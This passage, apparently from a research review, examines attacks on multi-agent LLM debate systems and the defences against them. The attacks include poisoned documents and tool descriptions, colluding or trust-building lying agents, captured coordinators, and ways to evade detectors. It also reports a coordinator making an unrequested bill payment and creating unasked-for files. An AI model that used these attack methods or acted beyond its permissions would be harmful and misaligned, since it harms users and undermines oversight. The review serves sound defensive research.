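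Both mixed groups had a majority of the stronger model and still got worse. The group with two copies of GPT-4o mini lost so little that the drop could be due to chance. The group with two copies of Llama lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points, but three copies of Llama also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points with no weaker model present. About half of the mixed group's loss therefore seems to come from debate itself and half from Mistral. Mixing models can also help, as a group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on mathematics.

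When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. Harmful switches did not decrease, and in many cases they increased.

Models also change their answers without any pressure from peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents reconsidered questions they had disagreed on without seeing one another's answers, and 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agents saw their peers' positions, and some of those changes were corrections. Without such a control, a count of switches exaggerates the influence of peers. Answering twice may likewise explain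 some of the accuracy that Wynn and colleagues' groups lost.

### Agents that make errors

Researchers can't directly set how often a weak model makes mistakes. To control the error rate, Huang and colleagues planted errors in two ways in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They either rewrote one agent's profile so that the agent would make subtle mistakes, or left the agent unchanged and altered its messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each one. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text comparison.

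Losses ranged from 5.5% in hierarchies to 23.7% in chains, and their order was the same for both kinds of planted error and for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The size of the hierarchy's advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchy's losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods without reconciling them with the 5.5%.

The comparison also favoured hierarchies in some ways. One of the two hierarchical systems was the debate by Liang and colleagues, where the faulty agent was a debater and the judge stayed honest. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. Programming performance also fell the most, by an average of 22.6% against 4.7% for translation, and one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems handled only programming.

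A faulty agent does more harm when it directs other agents. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who hands out the work. In Camel, a flat system of two agents, the score was 29.3 when the agent carrying out instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. These differences are modest, but they are in the same direction as the results for captured coordinators below.

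Code that ran but did the wrong thing did more harm than code with broken syntax, which other agents noticed. Spreading errors over more messages did more harm than putting more errors in each message. In three systems, performance improved when the share of corrupted lines rose from 40% to 60%, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

Planted errors sometimes improved the final result, by up to 12.1% when GPT-3.5 debaters compared texts. In one programming task, the code already contained a mistake when the researchers added another. A second agent spotted the planted mistake and asked for a correction, and the programmer fixed both. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious error can also interrupt a debate in which copies of one model keep repeating themselves, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

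They then tried two repairs on the more vulnerable structures. The Challenger is an instruction, added to every agent's profile, to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery. The table gives programming scores for a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Planted fault | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
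|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

When the faulty agent had a rewritten profile, the two repairs together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. The Challenger recovered most of the loss without an extra agent, so the honest agents could already find many of the errors and lacked only a role that let them object. But this result comes from programming, where mistakes are easier to demonstrate than in translation or ethics. The Inspector can rewrite every message, and the researchers tested only an honest one.

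### A persuasive liar

A planted agent can also argue for a wrong answer. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave one of three debaters a wrong answer and instructed it to convince the other two. Reminders between rounds stopped it from giving in. After three rounds, all three debaters, including the adversary, decided the answer by majority vote. Accuracy was 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in groups without an adversary, depending on the model and the questions.

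In a majority vote, a hostile agent can lower accuracy sharply without persuading anyone, because its own vote counts. If there are two possible answers and honest debaters are right 70% of the time, turning one of three voters hostile lowers the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 49%.

Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the first and last votes in the same debates. The adversary votes in both, so this change better measures the discussion's effect. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate on all four question sets. With GPT-4o, it fell by about six points on general knowledge and on medicine, but rose by 2.6 points on common misconceptions and by 8.8 on law. The honest GPT-4o agents also agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start.

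Longer debates didn't help. On the questions about misconceptions, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back, even in debates of nine rounds. Increasing the group from two agents to six raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount during the discussion. Warning the honest agents that an adversary might be present helped most of the models but not all. When the adversary chose the best of several draft arguments, GPT-4o groups lost 5.0 points during the debates on misconceptions instead of gaining 2.6.

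Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report a similar range in *When collaboration fails*, where one persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings didn't reliably protect their groups either. They also report that retrieved text can make a false argument more credible even when the retrieval is poor, but in the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, extra source text made little difference to a GPT-3.5 adversary.

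### An agent that blocks agreement

A hostile agent can disrupt a group by preventing agreement, even if the others never accept its answer. Berdoz and colleagues tested this with a game in which each honest agent starts with a whole number between 0 and 50. The group succeeds if all the honest agents agree on one of their starting numbers. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, and the group fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds. No number is better than any other, so the honest agents have no reason to insist on their own.

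Even so, only 41.6% of 600 games without a hostile agent succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were. A warning like the one Amayuelas and colleagues tried can therefore make an honest group less likely to succeed.

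The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, and even one sharply reduced the success rate. In nearly all the failed games, the group ran out of time before agreeing on a number. It rarely settled on an invalid one.

Under the classical bound for Byzantine agents, nine participants can tolerate two traitors if the others follow a suitable procedure. These hostile agents were also weaker than the theory permits, since each had to send the same message to everyone. With one hostile agent present, the eight honest agents could end the game on their own, since that took only six votes. But the honest agents were told that every agent had to propose the same number, which one hostile agent can always prevent. That wording may explain some of the stalling.

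In a debate, this kind of agent is most dangerous under a unanimity rule, since a majority can proceed without it.

### Attacks on three layers

Each of these studies attacks a group in its own way, which makes their results hard to compare. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, ran many attacks on the same system, at three layers:

- **Orchestration:** the coordinator's instructions, the way it hands out the task and forms the output, and the tools that change files, send email or make payments.
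- **Agents:** the instructions and roles of the debaters.
- **Resources:** the documents, files, emails and tool descriptions that the debaters read.

Five debaters propose answers, read one another's responses and revise once. The coordinator, another copy of the same model, reads the final responses and decides. Only the coordinator may use tools that change anything, so a debater can only recommend a payment. GPT-4o played every role unless the researchers stated otherwise. The benchmark's 356 tasks include factual questions, reasoning questions and office or banking errands, and they produce 3,958 test cases.

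The researchers ran each task with and without the attack. If the group answers 50 questions correctly without the attack and gets 10 of those wrong with it, the attack success rate is 20%. The rate of unauthorised actions is the share of all tasks on which the system reads or changes something outside the task's permitted list.

To see whether debate helps, Liu and colleagues gave the same attack to one agent working alone and calculated an amplification factor:

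amplification factor = rate under debate / rate for a single agent

Debate weakens the attack when the factor is below 1 and amplifies it when the factor is above 1. The table shows some of the results. The single-agent rates are approximate because they come from dividing the debate rate by the factor.

| What the attacker altered | Attacker's goal | Debate | Single agent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
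| Documents in a database | Wrong answer | 60.4% | 82% | 0.74 |
| A tool's description | Wrong answer | 49.1% | 56% | 0.87 |
| A file needed for an errand | Unauthorised read | 96.4% | 50% | 1.93 |
| A file needed for an errand | Unauthorised change | 78.6% | 64% | 1.22 |
| Documents in a database | Unauthorised change | 83.0% | 59% | 1.41 |
| A tool's description | Unauthorised change | 58.0% | 100% | 0.58 |

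The first row counts as absorption, but the debate still lost three fifths of its correct answers when documents were poisoned. The comparison is also uneven, because the attacker poisoned the databases of only three of the five debaters, while the single agent always had a poisoned one. An agent picked at random from the five would have a clean database two times in five. If clean agents never fail, that agent would be misled on about 49% of the questions, fewer than the debate was. The clean databases may therefore explain the absorption better than the debate does.

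In one of these debates, the question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The three debaters with poisoned databases answered John Clarke, and the two with clean ones correctly answered John Clauser. No debater changed its answer. The coordinator compared the evidence and chose Clauser, while the single agent accepted the false documents and answered Clarke.

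### Three compromised debaters out of five

Liu and colleagues attacked the agent layer by replacing the instructions of up to three debaters. Colluding agents all argued for the same wrong answer, independent agents each picked their own, and inconsistent agents told different peers different things, as Byzantine agents may. The table gives the attack success rate on factual questions.

| Compromised debaters | Colluding | Independent | Inconsistent |
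|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.81% | 7.55% | not tested |
| 2 of 5 | 16.98% | 11.32% | not tested |
| 3 of 5 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

Collusion works best because it concentrates support on one answer. Inconsistent messages, which are very troublesome in distributed computing theory, did the least damage because they split that support. The numbers of questions are small, though, since the rates for three compromised debaters fit 15, 6 and 3 questions out of 53. A single compromised debater has nobody to collude with, yet the colluding instructions still did twice as well as the independent ones. Differences in the prompts or chance must account for that gap, and could account for part of the others.

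Three determined colluders out of five would win every majority vote. In this experiment they won on fewer than a third of the questions, so a coordinator that could weigh evidence protected the group much better than counting votes would have.

The honest debaters held their ground as well. Of those that began with a right answer, at most 3.26% had a wrong one after the debate, in any of these conditions. **Most of the damage therefore entered at the last step, when the coordinator read five reports and sided with the three that agreed.**

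One question asked which film had the highest worldwide box-office takings. The answer was *Avatar*, but three colluding debaters reported *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest debaters began with *Avatar*, searched again and became unsure, one calling the evidence inconclusive and the other ambiguous. The coordinator then chose *Endgame* because the three debaters agreed on it. The colluders had not convinced either honest debater, but they had removed the only firm support for the right answer. A rate that counts only switches to a wrong answer can miss this effect.

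When the compromised debaters worked independently on the same question, all three settled on *Titanic*, but the coordinator chose *Avatar* because the case for *Titanic* relied on invented sources. Again, three debaters had agreed on a wrong answer, but this time the honest debaters had kept their answer and given evidence for it. Liu and colleagues used different prompts in the two runs, so comparing them can suggest an explanation but not prove it.

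Extra rounds of debate changed little. With three colluders, the attack success rate was 28.30% after one round, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three. Checking for unusually long debates would not have exposed the attack, because these debates typically used about a quarter less text than debates without an attack.

### Why wrong answers fade and unauthorised actions spread

A coordinator can give only one answer to a question about a film, so if it accepts *Avatar* it must reject *Endgame*, and it has a reason to compare the evidence. But it can take more than one action, such as updating an address and also making a payment, so choosing the right action doesn't rule out a wrong one.

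This happened in a banking task where the user wanted only an address update. The attacker had altered the file with the new address so that the agents would also read an old bill, which was genuine and contained an ordinary request for payment. The single agent read the bill but updated only the address. In the debate, two of the five debaters at first recommended paying the bill. After one round, all five did, including one that had earlier written that the task was just to update the address. The coordinator paid 98.70 and described the payment as part of the user's request.

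The debate did persuade honest agents here, but adding agents can raise the rate of forbidden reads even without persuasion. If one agent opens a forbidden file half the time, the chance that at least one of five independent agents does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The measured rate for the altered file was 96.4%. The same calculation doesn't apply to payments or deletions, because debaters in this system can't make changes themselves and must go through the coordinator.

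When three compromised debaters tried to make the system read or change something without authorisation, it did so on 100% and 96% of the tasks respectively. The same debaters succeeded on 28.30% when they tried to make it give a wrong answer.

Some unauthorised actions had nothing to do with the attacker's goal. In the independent run of the film question, the coordinator gave the right answer and then created an unrequested file with its analysis. The measure counts such files even if the system would have made them without an attack. Inconsistent debaters caused the fewest wrong answers and the most unauthorised actions (74%), but the measure counts a harmless extra file the same as a payment. The rate is therefore a better guide to how often a system exceeds its permissions than to how much harm an attacker can do.

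Limiting the coordinator's tools would stop many of these actions, whatever the debaters recommend. For example, a coordinator that only has to name a film doesn't need a tool for creating files.

### A captured coordinator

When Liu and colleagues altered the coordinator's instructions instead, the rates of successful attacks and unauthorised actions both reached 100%. An attack designed to waste computation raised token use to 181% of normal.

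The design made this result nearly certain, because the altered coordinator ignored the debaters and returned a chosen wrong answer, and nobody could overrule it. The researchers included the attack partly as an upper limit for the others. It is still a useful comparison, because control of the coordinator had a larger effect than control of three of the five debaters. The same model had protected the group from a false majority on most questions, but it gave no protection once the attacker controlled its instructions.

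The tests don't show how hard it would be to take control of the coordinator. An attacker who can edit only a document or run one debater may have no way to change the coordinator's instructions. But the coordinator reads text from every debater, and the banking case shows that it can act on a bad recommendation even when its instructions are intact.

### How much a stronger model helps

Liu and colleagues repeated the three-colluder test with newer models in every role. The attack success rate was 28.30% with GPT-4o, 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised actions fell from 49% to 12% and then 7%.

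The last success rate fits two questions out of 61. Even with GPT-4o, attacks that weren't aimed at the answer had success rates between 1.89% and 3.77%, probably because answers vary from run to run. So the colluders may have had almost no effect on the GPT-6 Astra group.

This is good news for systems built on current models, but the experiment doesn't show which agents account for the result, because the honest debaters, the compromised debaters and the coordinator all changed models at the same time. A newer coordinator may weigh evidence better, or newer debaters may give it better evidence. The compromised debaters may also have followed their hostile instructions less faithfully. Testing GPT-6 Astra in one role at a time would distinguish these explanations.

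A stronger model can also be a more dangerous attacker. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, altered messages lowered scores by about the same amount with GPT-3.5 (12.1 points) and GPT-4o (11.3 points). Rewritten profiles, which depend on the faulty agent carrying out its assignment, lowered them by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at making errors that the other agents overlooked. Similarly, *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were harder to persuade, but also more persuasive when they shared that reasoning with their peers.

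Most of these experiments use equally strong models on both sides. Their results give little idea of how an old debater would fare against a new attacker, which is a more worrying combination.

### Why the older losses were larger

In experiments from 2024, one lying agent in a group of three lowered accuracy by up to almost 40 percentage points, while in MADBench, three lying agents in a group of five overturned 28.30% of correct answers. Differences in experimental design explain most of the apparent conflict between these results.

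The older figure is the fall in accuracy over all the questions, while the newer one covers only those the group could answer without an attack, about 53 of 100. Losing 15 of those lowers accuracy by at most 15 points.

The adversary's own vote also counted in the older groups, where it was a third of the total. One hostile voter in five does less harm. If honest debaters are right 70% of the time, it lowers the accuracy of the majority vote by 18.5 points, compared with 29 for one in three. MADBench has no vote, and its coordinator can reject the majority's answer, which helps most when compromised debaters outnumber honest ones.

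The largest losses in the older experiments came from GPT-3.5 and small open models. GPT-4o lost little in those debates, which is consistent with MADBench, where GPT-4o debaters seldom switched to wrong answers. The newer debaters could also search documents on many of the questions, while the older ones mostly had to rely on memory when a peer contradicted them.

The remaining difference is the attacker's skill, which makes the low switching rate less reassuring. The colluders in MADBench followed written instructions, and Liu and colleagues say that better arguments might convince more honest debaters. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one specially trained persuader among three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, even when they counted only the honest agents' votes. Training the honest agents against such attacks largely removed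 the effect.

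## Trials of defences against bad agents

Training honest debaters to resist persuasion, as Ju and colleagues did, requires access to the models. Most other defences leave the models unchanged and instead adjust how much each answer counts, which messages get through, or what a debater may put in a message. In most of the trials, researchers fixed the attacker's behaviour in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who has studied them.

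### When a trusted agent turns

If some debaters are more reliable than others, their votes should count for more. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, weight agents by their contributions to earlier answers. For questions with two possible answers and voters who err independently, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is

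ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) apply this 1982 rule to debates among language models. An agent that guesses gets a weight of zero, and an agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names.

Suppose one of the five debaters on the moon question has answered 95 of 100 earlier questions correctly, and the other four are each right 70% of the time. The trusted debater's vote weighs 2.94 and each of the others weighs 0.85. If the trusted debater and one other choose Saturn while three choose Jupiter, Saturn wins 3.79 to 2.54 despite having fewer votes.

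If an attacker takes over the trusted debater and makes it vote for Jupiter, Jupiter wins by the same 3.79 to 2.54, even if three of the four honest debaters choose Saturn. The table gives the chance that the group is right.

| Trusted debater | Equal votes | Votes weighted by record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Hostile, with its old record | 65.2% | 24.0% |

Weighting gains about five points while the trusted debater is honest but loses 41 if it turns dishonest, so it is worth using only if the chance of that is below about 11%.

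The turned debater's weight also falls slowly as its record worsens. If someone marks every answer, it must be wrong 13 times in a row before three of the honest debaters can outvote it and the fourth honest debater combined. Its weight doesn't reach zero until it has been wrong 90 times. A long record makes a good agent's weight more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more trust to exploit.

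### Checking the current answer as well as the record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, try to catch the turned agent on its first lie. Their system works like this:

1. A program scores each answer, partly by how many different models agree with it. The rest of the score comes from a small language model trained to recognise right answers.
2. A second, much smaller network looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions or a false claim that everyone agrees. The program can flag at most three of ten agents in this way.
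3. The program raises or lowers each agent's weight according to these checks. A flag cuts the weight to less than a thousandth.
4. It limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model, selects seven of the ten agents, and takes a weighted vote.
5. Once the answer is final, it updates the records. A drop in quality moves an agent's recent record almost four times as fast as a rise does.

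The limit in the fourth step deals with clones. An attacker could otherwise multiply its influence by running many copies of one model, and honest copies often share mistakes anyway. For *m* agents on the same model, the combined weight can be at most

1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)

times that of the heaviest member, so three equal clones count as 1.11 agents. The program needs a reliable register of which agents share a model, and an attacker who runs three different models avoids the limit. It also does nothing in a debate among copies of one model, because all the votes shrink in the same proportion.

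Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them corrupted, on 100 tasks in each of mathematics, programming and emotion labelling. The attacks included agreeing on one wrong answer, changing a single arithmetic operation, and answering honestly to build a record before lying on every later task. The agents did not debate, and all the methods combined the same saved answers. The experiment therefore measures how well the methods handle bad answers, but not whether corrupted agents can persuade honest ones before the answers are combined.

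On mathematics, MiniRep scored 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven alternatives. Without an attack, MiniRep scored 66.8% and the best alternative 59.3%. Its lead was about 7.5 points in both cases, which suggests that MiniRep is generally better at picking right answers and that little of its advantage comes from resisting attackers. On programming, its lead under attack was only 0.2 points.

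Zhang and colleagues highlight results on programming tasks with agents that build trust and then attack. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions, by one to three points, and tied in two. But programming is a poor test of reputation, because every method in the comparison first checks whether a program passes the examples in the task, and this check counts for more than twice as much as the weighted votes. Broken code can fail the check even when it comes from a trusted agent. The training data for MiniRep's detector also included this kind of attack.

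An honest agent that is alone in being right can look suspicious under these checks, because agreement raises an answer's score and disagreement counts towards a flag. If liars control most of the models, honest agents can fail the checks for disagreeing with them.

### Replacing the leader with a median

In some earlier systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A hostile leader can waste a round, and a mediocre proposal can pass even if another agent has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Several workers answer the question independently, then several evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic, and share their scores with one another. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

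To combine the scores, DecentLLMs uses the geometric median. The five scores that an evaluator gives an answer define a point in five-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points:

minimise Σ ‖*z* − *a*ₖ‖

where *a*ₖ is the point from evaluator *k*. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. A liar can move an average as far as the scale allows by giving an extreme score, but its pull on the geometric median doesn't grow with distance.

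In a published example of DecentLLMs, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 out of 100, and one hostile evaluator gave it 0. The plain average would fall to 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2. The researchers then added more hostile evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and 0 to the others. DecentLLMs chose correctly with six hostile evaluators but failed with seven.

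Judging by the scores in the example, a plain average would have withstood five lying evaluators, only one fewer than the geometric median, because the honest evaluators had scored the hostile answer so low. That answer was easy to spot, as the researchers had made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. A plausible wrong answer would start much closer to the top, and the median offers no protection if the honest evaluators rate it highly. In the same example, the honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer fourth of ten, above two correct ones.

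DecentLLMs also answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. The researchers estimated the two lower scores without running the leader-based systems, by assuming that the leader's proposal would rank about a third or halfway down the list of answers. This assumption largely produced the gap. The evaluators, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also much stronger than the workers, so, as with GPT-5-mini judging small models, asking them directly might have worked better.

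The evidence for speed is more convincing. DecentLLMs reached agreement in about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile, while leader-based systems took longer with each consecutive hostile leader.

### Why a liar's confidence is worthless

Agents can state their confidence from the first question, before they have a track record, but a liar can claim any level it likes and outweigh honest agents that admit doubt. If the formula above uses stated confidence, an honest agent that reports 70% gets a weight of 0.85, while a liar that reports 99% gets 4.60, enough to outvote five such honest agents. A liar that reports 100% gets an infinite weight.

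Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent judge its neighbours' answers for itself. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Each round then works as follows:

1. The agent reads its neighbours' answers and scores them, ignoring any confidence they state.
2. It looks for neighbours whose answers it scored below its own and discards up to *F* of the lowest, where *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours it must tolerate.
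3. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

Older methods for networks of sensors or robots similarly discard the most extreme numbers. Written answers have no natural extremes, so the agent uses its scores to rank them. The network also needs enough links to stay connected when agents discard neighbours.

Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT, a method that relies on agents' stated confidence. Seven fully connected agents debated for six rounds: four strong models, two weak ones and one lying agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0. On 100 mathematics problems, the honest agents' majority answer was correct 49% of the time with CP-WBFT and 78% with Self-Anchored Consensus. On 30 common-sense questions, the figures were 16.7% and 83.3%.

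A harder test put four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol in debate with three liars on a set of competition problems. All four honest copies began with the right answer every time, but their accuracy fell to 10% with CP-WBFT and to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore prevented most of the harm done by debate, but a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three.

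The method guarantees that if no agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to a reliable agent. This doesn't help an agent that judges answers badly. Lee and colleagues describe an overconfident weak agent that throws away its neighbours' right answers and stays wrong. The liars in their experiments only replayed a weak model's wrong answers, which a strong model can often recognise as wrong. A liar that writes a convincing argument could earn a high score from the receiving agent and pass the filter.

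### Training a detector

A detector model specialises in the scoring that Lee and colleagues leave to the debaters. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, train one on more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated attacks. If *R* is the detector's score for a message, the main part of the training minimises

−ln σ(*R*(good) − *R*(bad))

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The detector therefore learns to score the good message in each pair above the bad one. In a debate, each protected agent runs its own copy and scores its peers every round. It stops reading the *k* lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate.

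This rule always excludes *k* agents, even in an honest group. With *k* = 1 and eight honest agents, each agent would stop reading three of its seven peers by the end of a three-round debate. The excluded agents would be those the detector rated weakest, which may include a lone agent with the right answer.

Feng and Pan tested a detector for hostile agents on groups of five honest and three hostile agents, using six sets of questions. Its accuracy was between 85.9% and 92.1% in the detailed results, although the abstract describes detection as "close to 100%". The detector wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents, or about one for every two groups, and missed 9% to 14% of hostile ones. Two existing defences were less accurate, at 68% to 79%.

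After three rounds, the groups scored 97% to 98% without an attack, 90% to 94% against the kinds of attack used in training, and 83% to 88% against three new kinds. Detection made debates only about 5% longer. Feng and Pan argue that an attacker that distorts its answers gradually, or imitates the style of good messages, would still fail, but they report no test of either strategy.

### Routing without a detector

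*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that scores every agent instead of trying to identify hostile ones. An agent's score depends on the share of agents that reached the same answer and on a test of stability, in which the program cuts off the agent's response partway and has the same agent finish it again to see whether the answer changes. Messages then go only from agents with higher scores to agents with lower ones, and each agent reads at most a fixed number of peers. Scores and message routes change every round, and a weighted vote over all the stages picks the answer.

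A liar that swaps the answer at the end of an honest response should fail the stability test, because its reasoning leads to a different answer, but one that writes false reasoning to match its false answer may pass. Colluders can also get the highest agreement scores when a question is hard. If three of nine agents give the same wrong answer and the six honest ones split evenly among three other answers, each colluder has an agreement score of 3/9 and each honest agent has 2/9. If all nine also pass the stability test, the honest agents will read the colluders' responses.

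To test SAGE, Quamar and colleagues had three of nine agents replace the answer in every message with a fixed wrong one. SAGE scored 5.8 points higher than SelfOrg, a similar routing system, on algebra word problems and 4.3 points higher on competition mathematics. But SAGE already led by 6.5 and 5.6 points on the same sets in the main results, which involved no attack. These scores show that SAGE is more accurate than SelfOrg, but they are no evidence that it resists corruption better.

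SAGE also has a step that could spread an attack. Before the agents exchange messages, the program selects a "strategy donor" with good early scores and adds guidance from the donor's instructions to those of the other agents. The rewrite uses only the agents' original instructions, which keeps out false answers. But if an attacker has altered the donor's instructions, the program could copy the attacker's guidance to the whole group. Quamar and colleagues corrupted only messages, so their test doesn't cover this case.

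### Debates that don't aim for agreement

*Free-MAD* (Cui et al., 2026) drops consensus as the aim of the debate, whereas the filters above keep the ordinary debate and choose which agents are heard. A rule that considers the whole exchange can count a right answer that a debater gave at first and then abandoned, which a vote on the final answers misses.

Stan and Napoletano have agents debate using a fixed set of move types. Each agent first proposes an answer. In two further rounds, it can propose again, challenge another agent's answer or concede to it. A program records only who made each move and which answer the move supports or rejects, ignoring the argument and any stated confidence. The program weights the moves by each agent's reliability, which it estimates from about 25 questions with known answers.

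In one trial of a defence, three models judged whether claims were true. In the attacks, one or two of them had instructions to argue for the wrong answer, support their allies and blend in.

| How the program decides | No attack | One hostile | Two hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Typed moves, one reliability per agent | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Typed moves, full pattern of each agent's errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
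| Standard regression on the same moves | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Reliability estimated without known answers | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |

With negative weights, the group can do better under attack than without one. In the moon example, if the program learned that the turned debater was wrong 95% of the time, the debater's vote for Jupiter would count as strong evidence for Saturn, and the group would be right 99.2% of the time. But this works only because the debater lies so consistently. The hostile agents in the experiment argued for a wrong answer in 87% to 100% of their proposals, so on true-or-false claims the opposite of their answer was usually right. An attacker who lied only on a few chosen questions would keep a positive weight.

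The last row shows why known answers matter. Without them, the program can only detect which agents agree, and when two of the three are hostile, it classes those two as the reliable ones. A standard regression does nearly as well as the typed-move method, so most of the protection comes from the known answers and the records.

Stan and Napoletano identify two attacks that defeat their method. In the first, an agent behaves honestly while the program estimates its reliability and turns hostile later, as in the weighted vote above. If the program estimates reliability again, it can recover once about a fifth of the questions it uses come from after the change. In the second, the attacker moves from agent to agent, so no single agent builds up a bad record.

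Debate also helped the attackers. With two hostile agents, the version that gave each agent a single reliability score was right 73.6% of the time when it used all the rounds and 93.3% when it used only the first proposals, because coordinated challenges had led the honest agent to change its answer. Without an attack, the later rounds made almost no difference on true-or-false claims, changing the result in a net 17 of 4,500 cases.

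### Restricting the evidence

In MADBench, one group of hostile debaters supported *Titanic* with invented sources. Debaters can't do this in *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. One advocate argues for the worker and another for the employer, and neither has a search tool. Separate agents search the statute and put the relevant passages on a shared ledger, and the advocates can cite only those passages. A program then checks that each cited passage exists and that each quotation matches it word for word. Like an evidence gate, this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the advocate is.

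On 500 questions, 6.4% of claims were unsupported when the advocates could search for themselves, and 1.2% were when they had to use the ledger. No advocate was hostile in these tests, so the figures measure how well the ledger prevents honest mistakes.

A hostile advocate could still quote a genuine passage and draw a false conclusion from it. The system decides which claims to accept using the score

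trust = 0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × stated confidence

where validity is the share of cited passages that are on the ledger, fidelity is the share of quotations that match the text, and provenance depends on how the system found the passages. An accurate quotation earns full marks for validity and fidelity even if it doesn't support the claim. The advocate supplies its own confidence, so a liar that reports 1.0 starts with a fifth of the total. In this respect, LabourCrew has the same weakness as CP-WBFT.

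Faria and colleagues set the threshold for this score using claims that people had labelled, aiming for a wrongful acceptance rate of at most 10%. The measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a model decided directly. The threshold's statistical guarantee depends on future claims resembling the labelled ones, but a hostile advocate has an incentive to write claims that don't. The ledger also protects only against evidence that isn't on it. If an attacker plants a false document where the search agents will find it, both advocates can cite it accurately.

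### Honest majorities, coordinators and clean accuracy

The table compares the defences by what they rely on and how they affect accuracy when no agent is hostile.

| Defence | Honest majority needed? | Trusted coordinator needed? | Effect with no hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | Yes, in practice | Yes | 7.5 points above the best alternative in mathematics, 1.8 below in programming |
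| DecentLLMs | Yes, among evaluators | No single one | No comparison with a plain vote |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Limits the bad neighbours of each agent | No, but someone must combine the answers | Main tests always include a liar |
| SentinelNet | Yes | No, but someone must combine the answers | Always excludes some honest agents |
| SAGE | Honest agents must agree more than liars do | Yes | 1.3 to 4.9 points above the best other multi-agent system |
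| Typed moves | No, given known answers | Yes | 1.7 to 2.4 points above a majority vote |
| LabourCrew | No, because nobody votes | Yes | Fewer unsupported claims |

A defence can work without an honest majority only if it has some other source of truth. For typed moves, this source is the set of questions with known answers, and for LabourCrew it is the statute. Both are hard to find for a new question on a topic such as foreign policy. MiniRep's small verifier could also be such a source, but the system still gives credit for agreement, and its tests included at most three bad agents out of ten.

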